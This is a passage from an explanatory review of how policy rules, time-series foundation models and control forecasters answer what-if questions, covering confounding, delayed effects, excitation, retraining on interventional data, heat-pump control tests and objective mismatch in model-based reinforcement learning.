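- The behaviour of households and firms is linear, so a shock twice as large has twice the effect. This suits comparisons of how strongly a bank reacts to booms and recessions, but not a change in its inflation target.
- Policy affects people only through the present and expected future path of the instrument. This fails if, for instance, people take a rate cut as a sign that the bank has private information about a coming recession.
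- Each rule leads to a single equilibrium.

The calculation also assumes that people understand the new rule and expect it to last.

To imitate any rule with this method, an analyst would need a distinct shock for every future period, but economists have identified only a few. McKay and Wolf therefore choose the combination of available shocks that comes closest to satisfying the new rule. They used two published series of US monetary policy shocks, one with short-lived effects on interest rates and one with more gradual effects, to study how the economy would respond to a shock that reduces investment. They could closely match several alternative rules, but not a rule that fixes the interest rate.

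Fujiwara and Pagan (2024), in *Re-Examining What We Can Learn About Counterfactual Results from Time Series Regression*, object that analysts cannot recover the effects of the news shocks from the data. Each observed series supplies one forecast error per period, and once news about future policy is included, there are more shocks than series. Shock series built from outside evidence, such as the two that McKay and Wolf used, can get around this for the shocks they measure, but not for shocks at other horizons. To evaluate a rule that requires a very different path of expected policy, an analyst must still assume more about how people behave.

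## How do today's time-series foundation models answer what-if questions?

Lucas and his critics argued about models whose equations an analyst could inspect. Planners now also use time-series foundation models, which developers pretrain on large collections of series. These models forecast a new series from a window of its past values, called the context, without further training. The newest ones also accept covariates, which are additional series supplied with the one to forecast, and let the user enter their future values. To ask a what-if question, the user enters two different sets of future covariate values and compares the forecasts.

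Tests published in October 2026 examined several ways a what-if query can go wrong. A common cause may distort the context, the effect may take time to appear, or the plan may go beyond anything in the records.

### How the models read a plan

Chronos-2 combines the target series with its covariates through attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to relate parts of its input. TiRex-2 does much the same in a recurrent network. Both accept covariates whose future values are known as well as covariates known only up to the present.

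TabPFN-TS treats forecasting as filling in a table with one row per time step. It predicts the missing outcomes in the future rows from the covariates in those rows, so it drops any covariate whose future values are unknown. TimesFM-2.5 itself reads only the target series. An add-on called XReg regresses the target on the covariates at the same time step. TimesFM then forecasts what the regression leaves unexplained, and the software adds that forecast to the regression's prediction.

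According to Bai, none of the four models was trained on interventions, and their documentation does not explain what the difference between two forecasts estimates. Thumm and colleagues note that Chronos-2 learned to use covariates entirely from synthetic series, some of which were generated from random causal graphs, but again without interventions.

### Records with a common cause

Bai tested the models on a simulated system:

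Z_t = 0.6 Z_(t−1) + noise

X_t = 0.5 X_(t−1) + α Z_(t−1) + noise

Y_t = 0.5 Y_(t−1) + β X_t + γ Z_(t−1) + noise

For example, X could be advertising, Y sales and Z demand. Advertising responds to demand with strength α, demand raises sales with strength γ, and advertising has an immediate effect β on sales. Bai set β to 1 in the main tests.

Each model received two kinds of context. In the observational kind, α was positive, so demand confounded advertising with sales. In the randomized kind, α was zero, as if the firm had set its advertising by experiment. Both times, the query was how much sales change in the first step if future advertising is higher by one standard deviation. Bai defines the confounding gap as the average answer per unit of X from observational contexts, minus the average answer from randomized ones. A forecaster that recovers the true effect has a gap of zero, but a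 gap of zero doesn't show that a forecaster recovers the true effect. TimesFM-2.5 without XReg also has a gap of zero, because it ignores advertising.

Ordinary regression provides a yardstick. Suppose α, β and γ are all 1 and the context includes past demand. A regression of sales on advertising, past sales and demand then finds the true coefficient of 1 for advertising. But a forecast also needs demand, and if the analyst estimates it from the planned advertising, a higher plan implies higher demand. This adds

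γ · Cov(Z_(t−1), X_t) / Var(X_t) = 0.43

to the answer. The regression therefore reports 1.43 from observational records and 1 from randomized ones, a gap of 0.43.

A better forecaster would not necessarily avoid this. Bai proves that even for the best possible forecaster of observational data, the difference between two what-if forecasts equals the true effect plus a confounding term. This term is zero if the variables the forecaster uses block every back-door path. Otherwise, it makes the same mistake as the forecaster with slope 1.5 in the advertising example.

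Bai varied α and γ and compared each model's gap with the regression's. A slope of 1.64 in the table means the model's gap grew 1.64 times as fast as the regression's. Bai set the true effect to zero for the last two columns.

| Forecaster | Slope, Z hidden | Slope, past of Z given | Gap left when future of Z is given | False effect, past of Z given | False effect, future of Z given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
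| Regression | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| TabPFN-TS | 1.00 | – | 89% | – | 0.44 |
| TimesFM-2.5 with XReg | 1.26 | 1.62 | 88% | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| TiRex-2 | 1.34 | 1.56 | 107% | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.64 | 1.78 | 58% | 0.47 | 0.16 |

With demand hidden, TabPFN-TS was as confounded as regression, and the other three models were more confounded. All four predicted a benefit from advertising when it had no effect. Given randomized contexts, they correctly predicted no effect. Longer contexts did not solve the problem. Chronos-2 still had a gap of 0.85 when given 2,048 past steps and past demand.

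Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 show larger gaps than the regression mostly because of timing. Half of each change in sales carries over to the next step, so the influence of demand builds up. The regression's gap starts at 0.3 to 0.4 and grows from there. The gaps of Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 are already 0.6 to 0.8 at the first step, as if the whole long-run association appeared at once. They nearly match the gaps of a cruder regression that leaves out past sales.

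Past demand made little difference to the models' answers. Chronos-2's average gap was 0.77 without it and 0.73 with it. The models' failure is worse than the comparison with regression suggests. According to Bai's equations, the confounder at the first forecast step is the last recorded value of demand, which Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 had in their context. Bai measured the gap at this step, where an ideal forecaster would use that value and have no gap. The regression has a gap there only because it estimates demand from advertising anyway, which Bai acknowledges is unnecessary.

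When the user also supplies future demand, the regression's gap disappears. Chronos-2 partly adjusted, while TabPFN-TS and TimesFM-2.5 adjusted little. TiRex-2 instead responded too weakly to advertising once demand was added. Its answer from randomized contexts fell from 0.97 to 0.63, and to 0.09 when demand influenced sales most strongly.

Bai tested the objection that observational records often cannot reveal the effect, so an associational answer is the best available. The test used pairs of systems that, like the two advertising models, produce the same distribution of X and Y. The true effect was 1 in one system and 0.5, 0.25 or 0 in the other. Without Z, no method can tell the two apart, and regression gave the same answer for both. With Z supplied throughout, regression recovered 100% of the difference between the effects, Chronos-2 recovered 75% and TiRex-2 recovered 34%.

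The models made these errors despite forecasting well. Bai also ran Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 on the DoTime test suite, which covers eight causal structures with nonlinear equations. Chronos-2 predicted the level of the outcome better than any other method, with a squared error of 0.44 times the outcome's variance, compared with 0.57 for a regression that did not adjust for confounders. But it got the direction of the effect right in only 68% of cases, compared with 77% for the regression.

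### What the probes found

Bai then looked for the missing information inside the models using linear probes, which are simple regressions that predict a quantity from a network's internal activity. Probes on Chronos-2 distinguished randomized from observational contexts with 96% accuracy. They also recovered the true effect, with an R² of 0.80 for randomized contexts and 0.71 for observational ones. For TiRex-2, the figures were 94%, 0.90 and 0.86. Bai concludes that the models represent the effect but don't use it in their forecasts.

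The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is weak. In the probe tests, the true effect ranged from −1.5 to 1.5, while the confounding bias, by the regression formula, ranged only from about 0.2 to 0.7. A probe that took the confounded slope and subtracted the average bias would have an R² above 0.9. A high R² therefore does not show that the network has separated the effect from confounding. The probes also could not recover the bias itself from Chronos-2 at all. The result for randomized and observational contexts is more informative because it shows that the network retains a cue it would need to adjust for confounding.

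### Effects that take time

Imagine a machine whose output moves a tenth of the way toward its input at each step:

y_(t+1) = 0.9 y_t + 0.1 u_t

If an operator raises the input by one and keeps it there, the output rises by 0.10 after one step, 0.19 after two and 0.65 after ten. But the output at each step doesn't depend on the input at that same step. If past inputs varied at random from step to step, a regression of output on same-step input would give a coefficient near zero and predict that no plan makes any difference.

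*Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models* (Won, 2026) found this error in two of the models, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS. The tests used simulated machines, including delayed systems, oscillators and systems with friction. A simulator can run the same machine from the same state under two input plans, so the true effect of changing the plan is known exactly. Won's what-if error is the size of the miss divided by the size of the true effect, so a forecaster that predicts no difference between the plans has an error of 1. With their default settings, both models had errors within 0.02 of 1 on every machine.

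For TimesFM-2.5, this result follows from how XReg works. When Won supplied 32 delayed copies of the input as extra covariates, the predicted effects rose to between 0.81 and 1.08 times the true size, although their shape was still poor. The limit therefore came from the XReg add-on and may not apply to TimesFM-3, a later version that takes covariates directly.

Chronos-2 does use the history of the input. Its predicted effects went in the right direction but were only 0.33 to 0.80 times the true size. On a simple oscillator, its what-if error was still 0.57 with 8,192 past readings. ARX, a standard regression of the output on its own past and on past inputs, reached 0.02 with 256. Multiplying Chronos-2's predictions by the best constant would have helped very little, because the predicted response also had the wrong shape over time.

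In these tests, however, forecast accuracy was a good guide to causal performance. The ordinary forecast error and the what-if error had a rank correlation of 0.92 across models and machines. Won's machines mostly respond to an input that could not be predicted from the past, so a model cannot forecast them well without learning how they respond to it. The input also varied independently of the machine's state, which removed the confounding that makes the two errors diverge in Bai's tests. Won warns that buildings are different because they drift largely on their own.

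### Too strong and too weak

Bai and Won tested three of the same models, but Bai found responses that were too strong and Won found responses that were too weak. Most of the difference comes from the contexts. Won's inputs were in effect randomized, and Chronos-2 also responded too weakly when Bai's contexts were randomized. In the tests that Bai later used to compare repairs, the correct answer was 1, and Chronos-2 gave 0.75 from randomized contexts and 1.72 from confounded ones.

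Bai compares the weak response to the shrinkage in ridge regression, which multiplies the coefficient by

v / (v + λ/L)

where v is the variation in X that the other inputs do not explain, λ is the strength of the shrinkage and L is the length of the context. The shrinkage should fade as the context grows. In Bai's system it did: with future demand supplied, Chronos-2's response to randomized contexts rose from 0.77 to 0.99 of the true size as the context grew from 128 to 2,048 steps. On Won's oscillators the response levelled off near 0.6 however long the context was. Won attributes this mainly to pretraining data that contained too few systems of this kind.

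The two errors can offset each other, so an estimate of about the right size may combine a shrunken effect with a spurious association. They can also compound, as when the true effect was −1 and Chronos-2 estimated −0.80 from randomized contexts and −0.42 from confounded ones.

Bai also used recordings from the Causal Chambers, two computer-controlled physical rigs built for testing causal methods. In the wind tunnel, the settings of an intake fan and an exhaust fan drift randomly, and the outcome is the air pressure. Because the settings are random, the whole dataset shows the true effect of the intake fan, 16.4 units of pressure per unit of load. But within a window of 576 readings, the two settings often drift together by chance, which looks like confounding.

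On this rig, Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 predicted only 0.2 to 0.5 of the true effect, and their predictions hardly changed with the amount of chance confounding. The typical error was 10 to 13 units for Chronos-2 and 14 to 16 for TiRex-2, compared with 16.4 for a forecaster that always predicted no effect. Regression predicted larger effects but could be much less reliable, with a typical error of 35 when it had only the exhaust fan's history. In the light tunnel, where the question was about the current through a red lamp, Chronos-2 predicted 0.6 to 0.8 of the true effect. These results are closer to Won's results than to Bai's simulations, so the over-response in the simulations may not be typical of physical equipment.

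### Plans that go beyond the records

*WHATIF-BENCH* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tests forecasters on plans that contain values they have never seen. The researchers started from simulated data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks, then imposed their own formulas for how each covariate changes the outcome. Every task has a history of events in which one to five covariates change temporarily, and the forecaster must predict the outcome during one further event. In a Replay task this event repeats earlier values, and in a Novel task it goes beyond them. For example, a setting might reach up to eight times its normal value in the history and between 13 and 20 times in the Novel event.

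The benchmark has 37,665 tasks. It has no confounding, because its designers drew the covariate changes at random and every covariate affects the outcome. The score, called skill, is the typical reduction in error compared with a forecast that repeats the last observed value.

| Forecaster | Replay | Novel |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 42.6% |
| TS-ICL (foundation model) | 80.4% | 23.6% |
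| XGBoost (decision trees) | 65.0% | 6.7% |
| Linear regression | 49.0% | −6.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are general language models, received the numbers as text with neutral variable names. They had the highest overall skill but took several minutes per forecast, while most of the foundation models took less than half a second.

Every forecaster had lower skill on Novel tasks. Claude's skill on these tasks was still 75% with one covariate but fell to 19% with five. Its skill on them also rose with more past events, from 24% with one event to 58% with 64.

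The baseline affects how large these falls look. As a percentage of the error from repeating the last value, Claude's error more than tripled, from 15% to 50%, while linear regression's roughly doubled, from 51% to 107%. When Ashok and colleagues used linear regression as the baseline, the drop from Replay to Novel mostly disappeared for the foundation models other than TS-ICL but remained for the language models. The ranking of the forecasters was the same with either baseline.

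Some of the error on Novel tasks is unavoidable. In one traffic formula, multiplying a driving parameter by f multiplies emissions by e^(0.12(f − 1)). Emissions are therefore multiplied by 2.3 at f = 8 and by 7.7 at f = 18. A straight line through the values at f = 1 (normal) and f = 8 would predict 4.2 at f = 18. The events up to f = 8 give some evidence of curvature, but the curve could still flatten afterwards. Success therefore depends partly on whether the forecaster's prior happens to match the formula. Ashok and colleagues also acknowledge that tasks with many covariates and few events may not contain enough information to separate the covariates' effects.

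### Sea temperature and carbon dioxide

Climate modelling provides an independent case. The Ai2 Climate Emulator (ACE) is a neural network that imitates a physics-based climate model using a small fraction of the computing power. It takes the current atmosphere and conditions such as sea surface temperature, predicts the atmosphere six hours later, and repeats. Researchers would like to use it for experiments that change one condition at a time.

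*Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) reports that two earlier versions fail at this. One was trained on simulations driven by the sea temperatures and carbon dioxide levels of 1940 to 2020. It reproduced the historical climate accurately, including years left out of its training. But when researchers raised the sea temperature uniformly by 4°C, it predicted that the land would cool.

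*ACE2-SOM* (2024) introduced the other version, which includes a simplified ocean. It learned from climates that had settled at one, two and four times the present carbon dioxide level. It was accurate for a settled climate at three times the present level, and reasonably good when carbon dioxide rose gradually. When researchers quadrupled carbon dioxide at once, the sea warmed slowly, as it should, but the rest of the simulated climate jumped almost immediately to the state it should have reached only after the ocean had warmed.

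Clark and colleagues trace both failures to the training data, in which warm seas and high carbon dioxide occurred together. The emulator received both inputs, so no common cause was missing. But as with neighbouring values of a slow series, the two inputs moved together too closely for the data to separate their effects. The 4°C test also used sea temperatures outside the historical range, which may have contributed to that failure. The sudden quadrupling is a cleaner test because the emulator had seen both the carbon dioxide level and the initial sea temperatures, but never together.

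Clark and colleagues remedied this by adding excitation to the training data. They ran nine new five-year simulations in which the sea warmed by 1°C a year while carbon dioxide jumped to a random level every 30 days. An emulator trained on a mixture of old and new simulations performed well in both experiments, kept its accuracy on the earlier tasks and needed about 25% fewer training samples than either earlier emulator. Tests that left the new simulations out of training confirmed that they were necessary.

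In this work the physics-based model supplies the correct answers, so the new emulator inherits that model's errors about the real climate. *ACE2* (2024) describes another version that can learn from a reconstruction of past weather instead. This would bring the emulator closer to observations, but the historical record contains no experiment in which sea temperature and carbon dioxide varied independently.

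### Retraining on interventions

Developers of general forecasters can also add the missing variation. Won continued the training of Chronos-2 for 26 minutes on 3,000 simulated series from machines with varied inputs. A cheaper alternative was to leave the model as it was, add random noise to the past outputs in its context, and average the forecasts over four draws. The table gives the what-if errors with 1,024 past readings:

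| Simulated machine | Chronos-2 | With added noise | Retrained | Best classical method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag with delay | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Oscillator | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Oscillator with stiffening spring | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Saturating system | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Oscillator with friction | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Noise in the data helped Chronos-2 before the retraining but not after, although noise would normally make a system harder to identify. Won's experiments do not explain why it helped, but the change after retraining suggests that noise compensates for something the pretraining lacked. The retrained model did well even on friction, which was absent from the new training data. A small specialised network trained on the same 3,000 series did almost as well, so most of the gain came from the data rather than from Chronos-2's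 earlier training.

The retrained model did less well on real equipment, where classical methods remained clearly better on three of the four measured systems. On a vibrating beam, their forecast error was 0.045 and the retrained model's was 0.195. On the Silverbox benchmark, retraining increased the error from 0.54 to 0.63, while ARX reached 0.08. Silverbox oscillates faster than the machines in the retraining data. When Won slowed the record threefold by resampling it, the retrained model's error fell to 0.27. Retraining also made ordinary forecasts worse. On 200 hourly series without covariates, the median error rose from 0.69 to 0.89 times that of a simple seasonal forecast.

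Adding noise did not eliminate the effect of confounding. Bai found that it reduced Chronos-2's gap by only 6% when the model had past demand, and by about a third when it had future demand. Showing the model examples from randomized experiments improved its answers in randomized contexts but did not change its answers in confounded ones.

Bai therefore retrained Chronos-2 on 3,000 series in which X was randomized, which took less than ten minutes on a laptop. In such data X gives no information about Z, so a model that infers Z from X forecasts worse. The confounding gap fell by about 80%, and it fell as much when confounding was stronger than any in the training range. But the average error on ordinary hourly series rose by 47%. Mixing in synthetic series like those from the original pretraining reduced this increase to 10%. The median increase was about 10% with or without the mixing,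 so the mixing mainly prevented very large errors on a few series.

A gentler method adjusts only a small set of added weights. Combined with the mixing, it cut the gap by 52% with past demand and 61% with future demand, while raising the average forecasting error by 1.4%. This met the target Bai had set in advance, which was to cut the gap by at least half while raising the error by at most 5%. But the repair achieved less than these percentages suggest. When the true effect was zero and past demand was supplied, the repaired model still estimated an effect of 0.41, compared with 0.47 before the repair and 0.42 for regression. Its estimate no longer exceeded regression's, but it was still confounded. The more extensive retraining lowered the false effect to 0.25.

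Neither retrained version of Chronos-2 reliably learned to adjust for a confounder. In the paired systems where supplying Z makes the effect identifiable, the model recovered 75% of the difference before retraining, 61% after the lighter repair and 48% after the full retraining. The full retraining also reduced the gap much less when the true effect was negative and the confounding positive. These results suggest that the model partly learned to discount associations by an amount typical of the training data. On the physical rigs, the fully retrained model still underestimated the effect in the wind tunnel, at about 0.65 to 0.75 times its true size, and overestimated it in the light tunnel, at about 1.6 to 2.1 times.

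Another option is to train on interventions from the start. *Interventional Time Series Priors for Causal Foundation Models* (Thumm and Chen, 2026) introduces CausalTimePrior, a generator that pairs an ordinary series from a random causal system with one from the same system under intervention. A small network trained on 100,000 such systems predicted outcomes under intervention about as accurately as autoregressions fitted separately to each test series.

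Thumm and colleagues isolated the contribution of interventions using DoTime, a more general version of the generator. They trained pairs of networks of the same size, one on interventional data and one on observational data only. Across three causal structures in which the effect is identifiable, the networks trained on interventional data predicted the direction of the effect correctly about nine percentage points more often. The gain was similar across three training runs and for series of 200 to 2,000 steps. With a measured confounder, the share of correct directions rose from 63% to 78%. Supplying the intervention's value at forecast time to Chronos-2 or to an adjustment method built on TabPFN did not substitute for interventional training, as it brought no such gain.

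The comparison is strong evidence that interventional data matter, but it does not show that the resulting model is good. The tests for each pair of networks used systems from the same generator as the pair's training data. On two suites with unfamiliar dynamics, a general interventional network had almost no advantage over its observational counterpart. On the suite of eight causal structures, the interventional network got the direction right in 66% of cases, compared with 67% for predicting the outcome's past average.

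Thumm and colleagues also applied a model trained only on synthetic systems to the wind tunnel, to predict a fan's speed after a sudden change in the intake. Its typical error was 661 revolutions per minute, about half that of repeating the last value. But it predicted nearly the same speed every time, and its predictions were no higher in trials that ended with a faster fan.

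## What happens when a forecaster chooses the control settings?

People who run what-if queries on a forecaster can reject an implausible answer, but an automatic controller may run thousands of queries a day and act on the results without anyone checking them.

The usual method is model predictive control. The controller generates many candidate plans for the coming hours, forecasts the outcome of each, and picks the plan with the lowest cost. It applies only the first step of that plan, measures what happened, and starts again. To heat a house, Raisch, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *Very Exciting*, minimize

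cost = Σ [w₀ · (degrees outside the comfort range)² + w₁ · u² + w₂ · (change in u)²]

where u is the heating level, from 0 to 1, and the sum runs over the steps of the plan. The weights w set the importance of comfort, low heating and smooth operation.

Replanning limits the damage from some errors. If wind cools the house more than expected, the next plan starts from the measured temperature. But a forecaster trained on ordinary records can easily end up predicting the same temperature at every heating level. The cheapest plan is then to leave the heating off, and replanning helps only if new measurements change the forecasts.

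### Records from a good thermostat

Suppose a house's indoor temperature equals the outdoor temperature plus one degree for each unit of fuel, and a perfect thermostat keeps it at 20°C:

| Outdoor temperature | Fuel | Indoor temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 10°C | 10 units | 20°C |
| 0°C | 20 units | 20°C |
| −10°C | 30 units | 20°C |

A regression of indoor temperature on fuel shows no effect. A forecaster that always predicts 20°C has a statistical risk of zero, but a controller that relied on it would burn no fuel on the coldest day, and the house would cool to −10°C.

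The outdoor temperature is a confounder, and here its influence completely hides the effect of fuel. Recording it doesn't help, because the thermostat always sets the same amount of fuel for the same weather.

Many methods for finding causes assume that effects do not cancel exactly, because an exact cancellation would be an unlikely coincidence. Kennaway (2015) objects in *When causation does not imply correlation* that control systems exist to produce such cancellations. In one simulation, the controller measured only the variable it was meant to hold steady, as a room thermostat does. The controller's output directly affected that variable, yet the correlation between them was 0.002. The output's correlation with the outside disturbance, which the controller never measured, was −0.999.

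In *The Fed's Thermostat*, the economist Milton Friedman (2003) compared the US central bank after the mid-1980s to a reasonably good thermostat. The money supply grew by 3.2% a year while velocity (the rate at which money changes hands) was rising and by 7.5% a year while it was falling, and inflation stayed low throughout. An analyst who compared only money growth and inflation might conclude that money has no effect on prices, although in Friedman's account the bank kept inflation low by varying money growth.

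### Excitation

An imperfect thermostat leaves more informative records. Suppose it adds a random error to each day's fuel. Fuel then varies between days with the same weather, and the indoor temperature varies with it. *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021) works through a similar case, in which a regression on both the outdoor temperature and the heating finds the true effects. A regression on fuel alone would still miss nearly all the effect. If the standard deviation is 10 degrees for the outdoor temperature and 1 unit for the random error, the estimated slope is 1/101, or about 0.01, instead of the true value of 1.

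Excitation is variation in a control input, independent of the system's state, that reveals the input's effect. Engineers often add it on purpose, for example by switching the heating on and off at random times. Let s be the standard deviation of the excitation and σ that of the indoor temperature's other fluctuations. After n independent days, the estimated effect has a standard error of about

σ / (s√n)

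Halving the excitation therefore means that an analyst needs four times as many days for the same precision.

For a standard class of linear systems, *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) gives conditions under which records from a running controller are informative enough without deliberate excitation. These hold, for instance, if the controller is complex enough or reacts with enough delay relative to the system. Adding a sufficiently rich random signal makes the records informative enough with any controller, but it worsens control during the experiment. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025) describes a sugar mill where records made under the original controllers were poorly suited to designing a faster one, so engineers had to run new experiments.

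Koch, Krug and colleagues (2026), in *BuilDyn*, compared two neural networks, each trained on a year of data from the same simulated house. In the first network's data, an ordinary controller kept the house in a narrow band of conditions. In the second's, the heating ramped up and down regardless of the temperature. They tested the networks across a range of starting temperatures and heating levels. The first network correctly predicted whether the house would warm or cool in 76% of cases, and the second in 96%. A network trained on many ordinarily controlled buildings was correct in only 54%, so more buildings did not make up for the lack of varied heating. The test covered the first 15 minutes of a single winter day in one house.

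### Chronos-2 and the heat pump

In *Time-series Foundation Models for Predictive Control*, Amria, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether Chronos-2 could serve as the forecaster inside a heating controller. They simulated 191 single-family houses from seven European countries and kept 30 for testing. Each house had a heat pump, and the control input was the temperature setting for the water the pump supplied.

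For each of 240 test cases, they simulated seven plans for the next 24 hours from the same starting state and in the same weather. One was the original plan, four shifted its setting up or down by 2 or 6 K (a kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius), and two added or subtracted a random pattern of 6 K. Comparing these matched probes gives the true effect of changing the plan.

To score the predicted effects, Amria and colleagues subtract the average over the seven plans from each true temperature y and each forecast ŷ, at every time step. With Δy and Δŷ for the remainders, the response gain is

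gain = Σ Δŷ Δy / Σ (Δy)²

Suppose two plans lead to 19°C and 23°C, and the forecasts are 20.5°C and 21.5°C. Subtracting each pair's mean leaves true remainders of −2 and 2 and predicted remainders of −0.5 and 0.5. The gain is 2/8 = 0.25, so the forecaster has predicted a quarter of the effect. Forecasts of 25.5°C and 26.5°C would give the same gain, because the subtraction removes any error that all the plans share. A gain of 1 means the predicted response has the right overall size, though its shape over time may still be wrong.

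With 21 days of ordinary records as context, Chronos-2 closely forecast the temperature under the original plan but predicted almost no change when the setting moved by 6 K. Longer ordinary contexts improved its forecasts but not its gain. Amria and colleagues then replaced the context with records in which the setting changed at random every one to six hours. The gain rose with the size of the changes and the length of the context. It approached 1 with 21 days of the largest changes, 24 K, which few households would accept.

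Forecasts of the original plan became less accurate as excitation increased. Anyone who chose the context by forecast error would therefore pick the ordinary records, from which Chronos-2 learned the least about the heating.

Missing information explains only part of the failure. A linear model fitted to each house recovered a significant part of the effect from the same ordinary records. The simulated houses are nearly linear, which favours that model, but its success means the records contained evidence that Chronos-2 did not use. Won found similarly weak responses even with varied inputs.

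Amria and colleagues also fine-tuned Chronos-2 on simulated houses. Because a house responds to accumulated heat, they gave the model moving averages of the setting over 30 minutes, two hours and eight hours. These changes helped most when the context was short. But the gain stayed well below 1 at every context length when the context contained no excitation.

### Seventeen houses under control

In a separate test, the forecasters ran the heating of 17 of the test houses for two days each. Every 15 minutes, the controller compared about 95 plans. The context was a moving window of the last two or five days, so it gradually filled with the results of the controller's own decisions. The table gives the average cost, which is the energy used in kilowatt-hours plus ten times the discomfort (squared degrees outside the comfort range, added up over the hours):

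| Forecaster | Ordinary start, 2-day window | Ordinary start, 5-day window | Excited start, 2-day window | Excited start, 5-day window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 365 | 179 | 500 | 162 |
| Chronos-2 | 224 | 318 | 209 | 226 |
| Chronos-2 with moving averages | 149 | 164 | 144 | 158 |
| Fine-tuned Chronos-2 | 171 | 175 | 172 | 145 |
| Fine-tuned, with moving averages | 141 | 146 | 138 | 146 |

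Chronos-2 had a large advantage with a two-day window mostly because two days are too few to fit the linear model well. With a five-day window, unmodified Chronos-2 did worse than the linear model after either start. The fine-tuned version with moving averages still did better than the linear model, by 33 points after an ordinary start (standard error 14.5) and 16 after an excited one (standard error 8.2).

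Amria and colleagues were surprised by how well the controllers did after an ordinary start. The kind of start hardly mattered for the two versions with moving averages. The researchers suggest that the controller supplies its own excitation. It searches among partly random plans, and its actions enter the context along with their results. Similarly, a controller that wrongly turned off the heating in the thermostat example would soon record a cold house.

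The results for unmodified Chronos-2 fit this explanation. By the end of a two-day trial, the controller's own data fill a two-day window but only 40% of a five-day one. After an ordinary start, the cost was much higher with the longer window. Amria and colleagues have not tested the explanation directly, and they caution that their experiments do not establish a link between response gain and control performance.

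A forecaster can control a system poorly even when its context contains its own past actions. In *Control Foundation Models across Changing Block Diagrams* (2026), a fine-tuned Chronos-2 directly predicted the inputs needed to bring a simulated system to rest. In the example trajectory, large oscillations persisted even as its history increasingly consisted of its own inputs. A model built around the system's structure brought the system close to rest.

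Training a network on excited records from other houses can reduce the need for excitation in the house it will control. Raisch and colleagues trained networks on 64 simulated houses and used them to control 32 others without further training, so no experiments would have been needed in those 32. Networks trained on ordinary records controlled poorly. The best networks trained on excited records had a cost 6.4% below that of a controller with a linear model learned on site, and 36.9% below that of a conventional controller. But all the houses came from one simulator, and a real house may differ from the training houses in ways that the 32 test houses did not.

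### Separating the weather from the heating

Another approach is to predict the effects of control with a separate model. *ThermoForce* (Wang, 2026) splits the indoor temperature into the path it would follow without heating or cooling and the change that the equipment causes. An unmodified foundation model forecasts the path, and a small physical model with 195 adjustable parameters predicts the change. The physical model's equations guarantee that heating warms the house and cooling cools it.

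Wang compared the forecasters on pairs of simulations that differed only in the thermostat schedule, with heating in Chicago and cooling in Phoenix. Errors are in kelvins, and the last column is the share of time steps at which the predicted effect had the right sign:

| Forecaster | Forecast error | Effect error | Right sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Heating* | | | |
| Foundation model alone | 0.817 | 1.439 | 0% |
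| Foundation model with covariates | 0.817 | 0.905 | 78% |
| Physical model fitted to ordinary records | 0.761 | 1.360 | 93% |
| ThermoForce | 0.817 | 0.751 | 85% |
| *Cooling* | | | |
| Foundation model alone | 0.749 | 0.640 | 0% |
| Foundation model with covariates | 0.749 | 0.331 | 68% |
| Physical model fitted to ordinary records | 1.391 | 0.640 | 1% |
| ThermoForce | 0.749 | 0.245 | 95% |

In heating, the physical model fitted to ordinary records had the lowest forecast error, but its effect error was nearly twice ThermoForce's. The foundation model on its own ignores the controls and predicts no effect, so its effect error is the typical size of the true effect. The physical model's effect error was only slightly lower, although the model usually got the sign of the effect right.

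In cooling, the same physical model predicted the correct sign of the effect only 1% of the time. Its effect error equals that of predicting no effect, so the effects it predicted in the wrong direction must have been tiny. This result resembles that of the regression on the thermostat's records. Wang warns that a model fitted to data from a running controller can attribute everything to the weather and nothing to the equipment.

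According to Wang's abstract, the model with the best forecasts predicted the wrong sign for the effect in cooling. But that model's forecasts were the best only in heating. In cooling they were the worst, so an analyst choosing by forecast error would have rejected it. Only the heating results therefore show good forecasts alongside poor predictions of effects. The abstract also states that covariates worsened the foundation model's predicted effects, but the table shows that they improved them in both climates. Covariates did worsen its ordinary forecasts for 19 real homes, raising the median six-hour error from 0.458 to 0.594 K.

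ThermoForce learns the effect of the equipment partly from pairs of runs with identical weather and occupancy, which a simulator can supply but a real house cannot. In a simulated control test over three two-week periods, it reduced discomfort by 33–84% and energy use by 4–9% compared with the building's standard controller. Wang also tested a controller that kept ThermoForce's model of the equipment but removed the foundation model. This controller used about as much energy as ThermoForce and caused more discomfort in two periods and less in the third. No controller in the test relied on a foundation model's own predictions of the equipment's effect, so the test does not show how much harm those predictions would have done.

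### Objective mismatch

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a model of how its surroundings respond to its actions, then uses the model to plan actions that earn a high reward. Developers usually train the model to predict the next state well, but the model that predicts best may not lead to the most reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*.

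In one test, they used a model for balancing a pole on a moving cart. They searched for small changes to the model's last layer that would lower the reward without making the predictions worse. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood that the model assigned to held-out data rose slightly. Because they searched for such a model deliberately, the test proves that one exists but not that ordinary training often produces one.

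*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) explains why the two goals can diverge. If a planner's predicted cost is off by at most e for every plan it considers, the true cost of the plan it chooses is at most 2e above that of the best one, since the planner may underestimate the chosen plan's cost by e and overestimate the best plan's by e. A low average error on recorded data doesn't limit e, because the plans can lead to states that the records don't contain.

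A low causal risk G would not limit e either. G is an average over interventions of ordinary size, but a planner looks for the plan with the lowest predicted cost, so it tends to choose plans whose cost the model underestimates.

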